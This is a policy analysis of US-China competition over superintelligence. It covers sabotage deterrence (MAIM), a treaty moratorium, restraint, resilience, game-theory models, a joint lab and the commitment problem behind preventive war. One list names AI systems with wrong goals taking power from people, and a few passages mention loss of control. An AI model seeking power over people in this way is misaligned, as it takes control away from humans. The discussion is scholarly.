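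Hendrycks and Khoja also say that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would bring. This is partly fair, since leaders who had never heard of MAIM could still panic over a rival's secret project. But the doctrine would give them ready plans for sabotage and a reason to use them early. Its defenders hope to offset this with talks and inspections, which they think states would accept under the threat of sabotage. MIRI considers this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but under MAIM it needs a believable threat to get the inspections. To escape the circle, it might have to threaten things unrelated to dangerous AI, which would look much more like blackmail.

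### Whether sabotage would succeed

A cyberattack on a training run would probably cause only a delay. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. It is also hard to cause widespread physical damage with malicious software. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached, according to MIRI. Data centres have different owners and use varied hardware, and an operator who noticed an attack could switch off the power.

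Abecassis has also taken part in war games about a race to superintelligence. The American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides, but no attack halted development in the games he saw. He acknowledges this is a small sample. The results of war games also depend heavily on what their designers assume about the effects of sabotage.

Mazarr doubts that missiles would do much better. He writes that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that the victim could rebuild, move its training elsewhere or spread it over several sites. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the largest data centres give off too much heat to be easily built underground, and that protecting AI projects against every kind of attack would take a lot of time and effort and make it harder to compete. They add that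 powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

Much of this disagreement comes from different ideas of what counts as successful sabotage. Mazarr and his colleagues ask whether sabotage could reliably stop superintelligence, while Hendrycks and Khoja think delay and added expense alone would be useful. A delay matters most when the attacker is close behind, so a six-month interruption might let China catch up in models but not in chips.

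The threat of sabotage might not deter a determined state, even if the attack would be effective. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr point out that a government that gave up its project under threat would lose about as much as one whose project was sabotaged, so it might continue and hope to escape attack. An attack could do somewhat more harm, because it could also destroy data centres that earn money from ordinary services. Still, to deter a government that thought its survival depended on winning, a rival would have to threaten more than the AI project. MIRI warns that this would mean threatening wider punishment, with a greater risk of war.

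Hendrycks and Khoja do not expect any state to continue its AI programme regardless of the consequences once it understands how others would respond. If one did, they say, its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions, and the gradual escalation would have given other states time to prepare.

### How the victim might respond

Wildeford and Delaney think that the target of sabotage could deter it. The American nuclear policy review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same threat to show that vague red lines can work. If the threat does work, it should also make China hesitate to attack an American data centre. Chinese leaders might decide that possible American domination was a smaller risk than nuclear war.

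Washington could strengthen this threat by promising massive retaliation, fortifying its data centres and concealing how far its AI had advanced. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. It would preserve the possibility of a decisive American victory, which Washington would have to give up under MAIM, along with any chance to use AI to make the world order more democratic. A president who gave in to Chinese threats would also look weak at home.

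Delaney later estimated the chance that MAIM will operate roughly as its authors predict at about 25 per cent, the product of three estimates (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6). He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China expected that, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through attacks. If it did, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down.

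The same figures imply a 42 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6) that Chinese attacks cause a delay of this length, and a 17 per cent chance (0.42 × 0.4) that they do so and the United States refuses to back down. These are one analyst's guesses, and they leave out American decisions that might prevent the confrontation. But even on a fairly favourable view of MAIM, there is a substantial risk of a serious conflict between nuclear powers.

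Whether the risk is worth taking depends on a person's other fears and goals as well as the chance of war. Delaney notes that someone who thinks humanity will probably lose control of superintelligence without a long pause might accept some strikes to get one. Someone who fears nuclear war more, or who does not want China to share power over the future, could reach the opposite conclusion. The first person would want data centres in remote places, with security weak enough for rivals to see inside and to attack by computer rather than by missile. But someone who wanted the United States to win the race would fortify them and threaten severe retaliation.

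### A treaty with force as a last resort

Some people who want to stop superintelligence would also accept military force, but only to enforce a treaty. In a 2023 *TIME* article, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called for an international moratorium on the most advanced AI. If a country outside the agreement broke the moratorium, he wrote, the signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted governments to fear a violation more than a war between nations, because he expected superintelligence to kill everyone.

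MAIM would let the United States and China continue to develop AI, provided neither tried to leap far ahead. Yudkowsky's moratorium would bind every country, including the ones enforcing it, so an attack would be easier to justify as the enforcement of a common rule. The proposal assumes that outsiders can recognise forbidden development while there is still time to stop it. A limit on large data centres would make such development easier to recognise.

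The threat would be most believable against a small country and least believable against the United States or China, the countries most likely to build superintelligence. If either refused to join, the signatories would have to threaten a nuclear power over something it had never agreed to stop. If both joined, they might seldom need force against anyone else, since together they could cut off most of the world's advanced chips. The signatories would also have to give up many of the medical and economic benefits of more advanced AI while the moratorium lasted.

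Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as a possible route to an enforceable agreement. They doubt that suspicious rivals would accept a voluntary halt unless each could detect and stop the others' violations. In their view, governments would first threaten sabotage unilaterally, then later agree on inspections and common limits because the alternative was so dangerous. MIRI wants governments to aim for earlier limits from the start.

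### Visible restraint by the leading state

The leading state could instead try to make its lead less frightening. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States might persuade other countries that it would not "trample" them, meaning use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They accept that this would be difficult and that AI may never give a country such power. But a rival that merely believed AI could do so might start a preventive war, and avoiding that war would benefit the United States too.

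A promise made today is hard to rely on because it has to bind a much stronger government later. A penalty that seems enormous now could be trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer and more powerful. Leaders also change, and even the same leaders might behave differently once they could dominate everyone else. Beijing would therefore need assurances about how a future American government would act in conditions no government has faced.

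Political scientists have studied how a state can make a promise believable by accepting some loss. Spending money to show good intentions would not help here. Suppose an aggressive American government expected to gain an amount *G* by dominating China and had already spent an amount *S* on looking peaceful. It would end up with *G* − *S* if it attacked and −*S* if it did not, so it would still gain *G* by attacking. A deposit *D* that it lost only if it attacked would reduce that gain to *G* − *D*. This would remove the incentive to attack if *D* was larger than *G*, but nobody knows how to arrange a deposit that large.

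A government that breaks a public promise loses some of its reputation, which gives it some reason to keep the promise. Yet American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. Other governments would have little power to punish a country that already dominated them.

Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining many smaller measures:

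- American officials would hold regular talks with rivals about how the United States intended to use AI.
- AI developers would write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that describe how a model should behave.
- The president would appoint military and political leaders with a record of restraint.
- Congress would gain more control over first strikes, covert operations and secret programmes for weapons developed with AI.

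None of these measures would be enough alone. Diplomats can lie, and developers cannot yet make models follow their specifications reliably. Even if a model refused to help attack another country, it might help build a successor that would not refuse. New rules for AI weapons could also alarm Beijing by suggesting such weapons were coming.

Patell and Guest also consider more drastic measures. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. The United States would therefore risk a real loss by attacking, but American companies could use the chips in the meantime. This arrangement would reverse the present US policy of bringing chip production home and preventing other countries from controlling its technology. An aggressive US government might also take the chips back by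 force, although it would have to do so at the same time as it attacked its rival.

Other possibilities are weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack, and systems that automatically disable important American assets if the United States strikes first. Rivals would have to trust that Washington had not secretly removed these limits or built other weapons without them. A rival might also fool the sensors, which could leave the United States defenceless during a real attack. Patell and Guest admit that no American government is likely to accept such measures at present.

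Restraint looks more practical if Beijing is uncertain how much danger it faces. The United States would trample China only if a decisive advantage were possible, the United States gained it, and the United States wanted to use it against China. If Chinese leaders thought each of these had an even chance, given the ones before it, they would put the danger at one in eight. American assurances that halved the last chance would reduce the danger to one in sixteen. That might make war unattractive, even if no one in Beijing fully trusted the assurances. They might need to last only until China caught up or found another way to protect itself.

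Delaney agrees that assurances could help a little, but finds it hard to imagine any that would bind the United States after it gained overwhelming power. He also notes that a dominant United States might have better things to do than confront China, particularly if China still had some nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja say that states cannot trust a rival that has superintelligence. Patell and Guest object that the rival could earn some trust before developing it.

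To follow this strategy, Washington would have to give up some secrecy, some presidential freedom to use force and perhaps the option of defeating its rivals completely. Patell and Guest compare this to moments in the Cold War when the United States arranged its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a war. The strategy would also be hard to combine with broad export controls. Narrowing them, as Pham and Scholten propose, would make promises of restraint more believable.

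### Resilience against attack

Besides using restraint to make a rival less eager to attack, a state could use resilience to make an attack less useful. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States strengthen its AI industry against disruption and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. In nuclear strategy, to ride out an attack means to survive it and still be able to respond. The strategy aims to avoid disaster however the race to AGI develops, rather than to win or slow the race, and to leave American leaders with as many choices as possible afterwards.

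Mazarr combines resilience with restraint in a proposal he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. Washington would improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and spread out, conceal and defend its AI infrastructure. It would also protect the rest of society against AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological weapons and accidents, which Mazarr considers more likely than a sudden bid for world domination.

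This is nearly the reverse of MAIM, which requires AI projects to remain vulnerable. Mazarr argues that MAIM rests on a misreading of the Cold War, when peace depended on each side's ability to survive a first strike and retaliate. If neither country could cripple the other's AI, neither would gain much by trying. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a heavily protected and secret race would instead cause panic, because a state that could no longer stop its rival with limited sabotage might turn to all-out war.

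The choice between these views depends largely on how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to come through many small advances, at different times in different fields, with years of testing and manufacturing before a discovery changes the balance of power. A country slightly behind would then have time to adapt. If automated research instead turned a small lead into an overwhelming one within months, well-protected data centres would not help the losing side much, and could even help the winner by protecting its project until it succeeded.

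Secrecy also conflicts with reassurance in Mazarr's plan. He wants the United States to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI while hiding parts of its own. If China did the same, each side would find it harder to confirm that the other was not close to a breakthrough. The two governments could reduce this problem by protecting their data centres openly and sharing some information about how they use them, but they would lose some of the protection that concealment provides.

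Resilience would cost money and reduce efficiency, since companies would need spare capacity and might have to divide work among smaller, more distant sites. It would also leave Washington without a way to stop a dangerous Chinese project. But Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that a state that lost the sprint to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it was more resilient. The United States would need more than stronger data centres to become resilient, because American companies would still need new chips if a war cut off Taiwan.

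## The case for cooperation and joint research instead of a race

Threats of sabotage, promises of restraint and better-protected data centres are all ways of managing a race in which one country might pull decisively ahead. According to Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, the Trump administration bases its AI policy on the belief that the United States can and should win this race. Critics think "race" is the wrong word. They fear that governments that believe they are in a race will provoke the attacks they fear, and they want the United States and China to do some of the work on AI together.

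Alvin Wang Graylin, one of these critics, is a technology executive who has worked in and between the two countries for 35 years. He made the case with Paul Triolo in January 2025 and has since extended it in essays and interviews. Triolo has also warned that fear of American AGI could endanger Taiwan.

### Whether there is a finish line

Graylin argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) that AI development, unlike a race, has no finish line, because AI systems improve gradually at many different skills and rivals soon copy each advance. He points out that even the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. In Cursor, a popular programming tool, the leading AI model changed nearly every month in 2025.

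Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make a more careful version of the argument in *Against racing to AGI*. They picture AI advancing through numbered levels. People who favour racing assume that at some level the leader could dominate a rival just one level behind, but the leader might have to reach level 30 to dominate a rival at level 15. Being first would then matter only if the lead was very long, and a rival can shorten a long lead by stealing the leader's model. On a five-step scale of computer security, AI companies are generally at step 2 or 3, and only step 5 would keep out the most capable governments.

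Armed forces also take time to adopt new models. Graylin writes that the Pentagon can need more than 12 months to approve an AI model for classified work, and that American planners reportedly prepared recent operations against Iran with a version of Claude that was 20 months old. A country could lose a lead of a few months before its armed forces started using the better model.

All this makes it doubtful that a small lead would be decisive, but doesn't rule it out. The turnover in Cursor is weak evidence about countries, because one American company can lose first place to another while China stays months behind. Graylin puts the gap between the US and China at two or three months, near the bottom of the range of published estimates. Delaney notes that a small lead could grow rapidly once AI systems do AI research themselves.

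Graylin doubts that this would happen. In *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations interview, he said that new knowledge comes from experiments, which take time no matter how intelligent the system planning them is. This argument is stronger for drugs and weapons, which somebody has to build and test, than for AI software, which computers can test by themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue instead that a country that rushed through such a period would be more likely to lose control of its AI, and then no government would have the advantage.

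### Whether the two countries want the same thing

Chinese policy emphasizes using AI widely more than building the most powerful model. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that China's main national plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on bringing AI into different industries. The five-year plan that Beijing published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government also hasn't made a concerted effort to gather the country's computing power in one place, which a state project to build AGI would probably require.

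Graylin's best evidence is Beijing's response to the H200, an Nvidia chip he says is probably about twice as good as what Huawei makes. Beijing restricted imports after Washington allowed sales, and a government desperate to reach AGI first would have taken every chip it could get. But Beijing may also have given up some speed to build up Huawei because it expected a long race and feared that Washington would cut off the chips again. Chinese companies don't all share Beijing's priorities. The heads of several, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI, and Chinese labs have gone to great trouble to rent Nvidia chips abroad.

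American executives often say they cannot slow down because China would not. Graylin answers that China already regulates AI more heavily than the United States or Europe. China's internet regulator has checked more than 700 models before their release, and developers are liable for some of the harm their models do. These rules show that Beijing is willing to burden its own companies, but many of them concern propaganda, deepfakes and addictive products, so they are weaker evidence that Beijing would accept a limit on how powerful models become.

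Believing in a race could also start one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that races may persuade its rival that it has to race too. Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns in *Beyond the AI Race* that the language of racing is changing how officials, companies and the public in both countries see the whole relationship. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 complained that the new American AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

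### Commercial interests on both sides

Many of the people who talk about a race would profit from one. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". His company, Scale AI, had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Two months after the advertisement, he co-authored the paper that proposed MAIM. Transformer also reports that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun a huge AGI project and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

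Companies have used China as an argument against regulation too. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead.

Both sides of the debate over export controls have interests of their own. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips in China, calls the controls misguided and says America wins by sharing its technology. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's page on him, Alvin W. Graylin has held senior jobs at Intel, IBM and the Taiwanese electronics company HTC and has invested in more than 100 young companies. The publication Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The foundation has also paid for work at RAND and at a Georgetown University centre whose former staff helped design the controls, and it has close links with Anthropic,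 which supports the controls.

These interests help explain why some arguments get so much publicity, but a company can profit from an argument that is correct. Anthropic would gain if the controls held back its Chinese competitors, and Nvidia would gain if Washington lifted them, whether or not the two countries are in a race.

### Dangers that both countries share

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning something about as bad as the deaths of 100 million people:

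- AI systems with the wrong goals could take power from people.
- A person or group in control of AGI could use it to dominate everyone else.
- A government could start a preventive war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
- A series of smaller disruptions could weaken societies until they collapsed.
- People could hand over more and more decisions to AI, each for a sensible reason, until they no longer controlled their own institutions.

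Better methods of making AI follow instructions would directly address only the first of these. The others also need laws, treaties and changes in habit, which take more time than a race allows.

A race would also hamper technical safety research. If it made AI progress twice as fast, researchers would have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaced it. And much of that research consists of testing models for dangerous abilities, which is of little use if a developer that finds one keeps going for fear of falling behind.

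Graylin thinks the most certain danger is misuse by criminals and terrorists. Governments have pointed weapons at each other for decades without firing them because they fear retaliation, but a terrorist group may not care. An AI-designed virus would threaten Chinese and Americans alike.

In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that developing AGI faster could increase stability. It might, for instance, shorten the period in which neither government knows how close the other is to AGI. A shared danger also doesn't guarantee cooperation, since each government may prefer to face it with the most powerful AI under its own control.

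### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Game theorists model this conflict between private and shared interests as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 0). Both therefore race and get 2, although they would each get 3 if both held back. A promise to hold back doesn't change this by itself, because each country would gain by breaking it.

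The stag hunt comes from a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. Suppose a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter and a hare 3, and a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets nothing. If one hunter thinks the other will cooperate with probability *p*, hunting the stag is worth 4*p* on average, which is more than 3 only if *p* is more than 3/4. A hunter who is 70 per cent sure of the other should still go for the hare. But once both are hunting the stag, neither gains by leaving. The hunters would cooperate if they trusted each other enough, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma even complete trust would leave each player tempted to cheat.

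Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AI looks like a prisoner's dilemma only to people who underestimate the dangers of racing and overestimate the benefits of winning. They start with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and revise them in three steps.

| Outcome, with payoff to one country | As supporters of racing see it | After counting the dangers of a race | After doubting the decisive advantage | After adding the gains from cooperation |
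|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is a stag hunt, but this result depends heavily on the final step. In the column before it, a country still never does worse by racing. So someone who accepts all the warnings about the race but expects little from cooperation has no reason in this game to hold back.

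Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also say that only the order of the payoffs matters, not their size. The order shows that cooperation could be stable, but not how much trust it needs. With the numbers in the last column, holding back has the higher expected payoff if 5*p* > 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* > 1/3. In the hunters' example, *p* had to exceed 3/4. A government deciding whether to trust its rival would need to know which threshold is closer to the truth, but nobody can measure these payoffs.

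Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, also arrive at the stag hunt, but through a different argument. They think AI is unlike a prize that only one runner can win, because one country's use of an AI model does not stop another from using it. This is true of the models, but only one country can hold a military lead.

Graylin believes the commercial side of AI resembles a stag hunt and the military side a prisoner's dilemma, both played over many rounds. He sees the United States as pursuing superintelligence (the stag) alone while China puts ordinary AI to work (the hares). He would have both countries focus on ordinary AI first and pursue superintelligence together once they understood its dangers. The comparison holds only if the United States can't achieve superintelligence alone, and people who favour racing believe that it can.

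### What RAND's models add

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND paper, examines when the race is a prisoner's dilemma and when it is closer to a stag hunt. Two countries each choose careful or accelerated development, and one of them is certain to build AGI first. The first gets *A* and the second gets a smaller amount, *B*. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to *x*, less than a half. Acceleration by either country reduces both countries' payoffs by *c*, which represents the harm from accidents, misuse and war.

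A country whose rival is careful can raise its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x* by accelerating. On average it gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. If *c* is larger, mutual care and mutual acceleration are both stable.

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2. A country then gains 0.3 × 80 = 24 by accelerating. If the shared cost is 10, both countries accelerate, but if it is 30, each country would rather be careful as long as it expects the other to be careful too.

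In this model, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will always accelerate too, because it bears the full cost *c* either way. Abraham and colleagues assume that two reckless countries are no more dangerous than one, and they list this among the assumptions that future work could change. If two were more dangerous, a country might hold back even against a racing rival, as long as the extra danger from joining in reduced its payoff by more than 24. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both governments see the same risks and rewards, which real governments plainly do not.

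The model is more realistic if the countries choose again in each round and AGI may or may not arrive in that round. Both countries then also care about what they earn from ordinary AI before AGI arrives. With the shared cost at 10, accelerating has a net gain of 14 in the round when AGI arrives. Suppose each country picks one policy and keeps to it. If the chance of AGI is 10 per cent a round, both countries will stay careful if careful development earns at least about 1.6 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 per cent, it has to earn at least 14 more. Cooperation is therefore easier to begin while AGI still seems distant, and governments that wait for clear signs of AGI may start too late.

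Countries can also punish cheating by speeding up their own AI development in return. Graylin thinks such repeated dealings favour cooperation. Abraham and colleagues agree that they can, if each country can detect cheating and both gain more in the meantime from careful development than from mutual acceleration. The second condition is far from certain, since customers and investors tend to reward speed.

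*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, is more pessimistic. In its simplest game, the two countries sabotage each other even though cooperation would give them the highest economic growth. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the chance of a pre-emptive strike makes the outcome worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes growing dangers to both countries, such as misuse or loss of control. The two RAND papers disagree about whether repetition helps, but in both, cooperation becomes more likely when the shared danger is large.

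### A joint US-Chinese laboratory

The boldest proposal, from Goldstein and Salib's *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), is for the two countries to build their most advanced AI together. The United States and Russia partly disarmed by limiting nuclear missiles, but Goldstein and Salib consider AI disarmament hopeless because a country that gives up advanced AI also gives up the medicines and wealth it might bring. A country that builds fewer missiles, by contrast, can spend the money on schools and hospitals.

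They see more promise in the fact that anyone can copy a model at almost no cost. The leader could end the race at any moment by giving its best model to the other side. But neither government could be sure that the other had not kept a better model for itself. Goldstein and Salib's solution is a joint laboratory that is always the best in the world, so that each country knows it has the most advanced AI available. The laboratory would work as follows:

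- A leading American company and a leading Chinese one, for example OpenAI and DeepSeek, would merge their staff, knowledge and intellectual property. Goldstein and Salib suggest the name OpenSeek.
- Both governments would direct their AI investment to the laboratory, which would offer the highest pay and soon own the largest stock of computing power in the world.
- It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version, each suited to that country's politics and values.
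- The two countries would split the computing power for running the models roughly equally, so that each could run about as many copies as the other.

With no rival to outrun, the laboratory could also take more time over safety.

The most serious difficulty is that either country could run a secret project alongside the joint one. That country could take everything the joint laboratory learned and add a few discoveries of its own. Goldstein and Salib rely on the laboratory's superior staff and equipment to keep it ahead. But in the United States, private companies pay for most AI development, and the government cannot easily redirect their money. If Google or Anthropic built a better model than OpenSeek, China would be behind again and the arrangement would lose its purpose. To prevent this, the US government would have to absorb or restrain the country's most successful AI companies.

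The risk of theft counts both for and against a joint laboratory. Chinese researchers inside the laboratory could take home methods they would otherwise have to steal, and so could Americans. Goldstein and Salib welcome such leaks between the two countries because they want both to know the same things. If AI companies can't keep out determined governments anyway, Washington would also give up less than it seems. But a third country or a criminal group might find it easier to steal from a large laboratory whose employees answer to two governments.

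Both countries' armed forces would presumably use the models. Equal strength would remove the fear of falling behind, which is the main motive for a preventive attack. But if AI gave a large advantage to whoever struck first, two equally armed countries could each still be tempted to attack. Japan, India and Europe might also be alarmed if the two strongest powers shared a technology that no one else had, and Taiwan would have particular reason to worry.

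The two national versions would settle only some of the differences in values. Each country could decide how its version answered questions about politics or religion, but the partners would still have to agree on what the base model learned and which dangerous skills to remove. American researchers would also know that their work might improve Chinese censorship and surveillance, and some Chinese researchers would have similar doubts about helping to improve American weapons.

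According to Epoch AI, the United States has added about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022. To share this computing power equally without building more, it would have to give up over 40 per cent of its portion. Washington would also have to reverse its export controls completely before the laboratory could open, and no American government is likely to do that soon.

### A "CERN for AI"

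Other proposals take their name from CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, where many countries share machines that none wanted to pay for alone. In Graylin's version, developers would pool their existing data centres to train one very capable model, and companies would then compete to adapt it for medicine, business and other uses. He thinks it is wasteful for about a hundred laboratories to build nearly the same thing. He says their demand for chips and electricity has helped push the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre from $10–12 billion to $45–50 billion within two or three years.

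Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, would start smaller. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he describes a growing coalition of companies and countries that would design highly secure chips and data centres together, share safety research, and agree on a plan for developing AI well beyond human ability. The coalition could begin with friendly countries and admit rivals later, which makes it easier to start than OpenSeek. Until China joined, though, Beijing might see it as one more alliance against China.

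The comparison with CERN makes both plans look better than they are. CERN's founding treaty rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. Its members could agree to this because a new particle has no obvious use in war. An advanced AI model has many obvious military uses, and publishing it would make it available to the criminals and terrorists whom Graylin fears most.

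### How much researchers already work together

Ordinary scientific cooperation between the two countries is extensive. The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, more than any other pair of countries. The figure comes from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, which also found that the number of joint papers is growing more slowly than before.

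The most prestigious work shows a similar pattern. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* found that 141 of the 5,290 papers at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, had authors at both American and Chinese institutions. Ben's Bites' *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS* gives the previous year's figure as 134 of 4,497. The number of joint papers rose slightly, but their share fell from 3.0 to 2.7 per cent.

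Joint work also seems to be better than average. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli et al., 2024) examines more than 350,000 AI scientists and five million papers and finds that the two countries' joint work had more impact. Cooperation may not have caused the difference, because successful scientists find foreign partners more easily, and a paper with authors in two large countries has more colleagues ready to cite it. CSET's *Research Impact, Research Output, and the Role of International Collaboration* calculates that, across all sciences, removing joint papers would cut the output of China's partners by a larger share than China's own.

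Political disputes are starting to affect this work. In April 2026, after a quarrel over NeurIPS, Chinese scientific bodies asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how those conferences could become more competitive, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). Yet China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a runner-up in an essay contest, argues that joint research on how to govern AI has intensified under the second Trump administration even as cooperation on policy has broken down.

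Co-authorship is good evidence that American and Chinese scientists can work together on research they mean to publish. We can infer little from it about whether a joint laboratory like OpenSeek would work, because leading American companies keep their most valuable methods secret even from each other.

### Narrower joint safety research

Cooperation limited to safety would fit better with what scientists already do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that the two countries jointly develop technical safety methods, ways to prevent serious misuse, and plans to help societies adapt to AI. Each project could go ahead without the others. They add that deterrence and cooperation might help each other, since threats could provide more time and joint research could make better use of it, unless the threats created enough hostility to end cooperation.

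Graylin's proposals are more practical. The US and Chinese governments would set up hotlines so that neither mistook a terrorist's cyberattack for an attack by the other. They would warn each other of security flaws in banks and power grids. They would also agree on a list of dangerous genetic sequences and require machines that make DNA to block them. Graylin says nearly all of these machines come from the United States or China, so the two countries could put most of this safeguard in place themselves.

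Even these projects would have military uses. A method that makes a model follow instructions reliably would also make it a better weapon, and spies value the security flaws that Graylin wants governments to reveal. Governments would probably share the less useful flaws and keep the rest secret. The list of genetic sequences looks easiest to agree on, because neither country gains much from letting a third party make a virus.

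Small projects also need less trust. In the hunters' example, a country that cooperated got 0 if its partner did not, so it needed to be more than 75 per cent sure that its partner would cooperate. If a failed joint project still left the country with 2, because it had shared little and learned something, that threshold would fall to 50 per cent.

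## Does denying a state a technology lead it to attack?

The US government hopes its chip controls will preserve an American lead without a war. Critics such as Triolo fear the controls could cause a war by persuading China's leaders that their position will only get worse. Political scientists have long studied wars that begin this way, mostly in connection with growing armies and economies. Some historical evidence comes from Japan, which lost its main oil supply in 1941 and went to war about four months later, and from several governments that have bombed, or decided not to bomb, a rival's nuclear programme.

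### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides value, so if two governments could foresee a war's result, both would do better to agree to it without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers is that a state growing stronger cannot make a believable promise about how it will behave later.

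Suppose a rising state will soon overtake a declining one. The rising state wants to avoid war while it is still weaker, so it offers generous terms for years to come. Once it is stronger, though, it can demand new terms, and no court or police force will hold it to the old ones. The declining state knows this and may attack now, even if its rival has done nothing hostile and sincerely wants peace. Fearon called this a commitment problem. Better information does not solve it, because the two governments may already agree about who is rising and how fast.

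Either China or the United States could be the declining state in a dispute over AI. If the controls work, they reduce the US government's fear of decline by adding to China's, because China falls further behind and has a reason to act early. If they fail, the United States loses its lead and has the same reason.

### How large the change in power has to be

A simple model makes Fearon's argument more exact. Two states dispute a prize, such as control of a region, that pays 1 in every period to whoever holds it. A war would give the prize to the winner for good. The declining state's choice depends on four numbers:

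- *p*₁ is its chance of winning a war now.
- *p*₂ is its chance of winning in the next period, after which the balance of power stops changing.
- *d*, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to the next period compared with the present one.
- *c* is what a war would cost it.

A prize that pays 1 for ever is worth 1 + *d* + *d*² and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − *d*). On average, then, fighting now is worth *p*₁/(1 − *d*) − *c*. If the declining state waits, the most its rival can give it this period is the whole prize, or 1. After that it can count only on what it could gain by fighting in the next period, *p*₂/(1 − *d*) − *c*, or on nothing if that amount is negative. The rising state would have no reason to offer more. The declining state therefore fights now if

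*p*₁/(1 − *d*) − *c* > 1 + *d* × max(0, *p*₂/(1 − *d*) − *c*),

where "max" means the larger of the two amounts in the brackets.

If *d* is 0.9, the whole prize is worth 10. If the state's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and a war costs 4, fighting now is worth 6 − 4 = 2. A later war would be worth 3 − 4 = −1, so the state would not fight it, and waiting is worth only 1. The state therefore attacks now, and it would do so at any cost below 5, which is half the value of the whole prize.

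If the declining state's chance of winning will fall only to 0.55 and a war reduces its payoff by 1, fighting now is worth 5 to it and waiting is worth up to 1 + (0.9 × 4.5) = 5.05. The two states can then make a deal, but the rising state has to give up at least 95 per cent of this period's prize.

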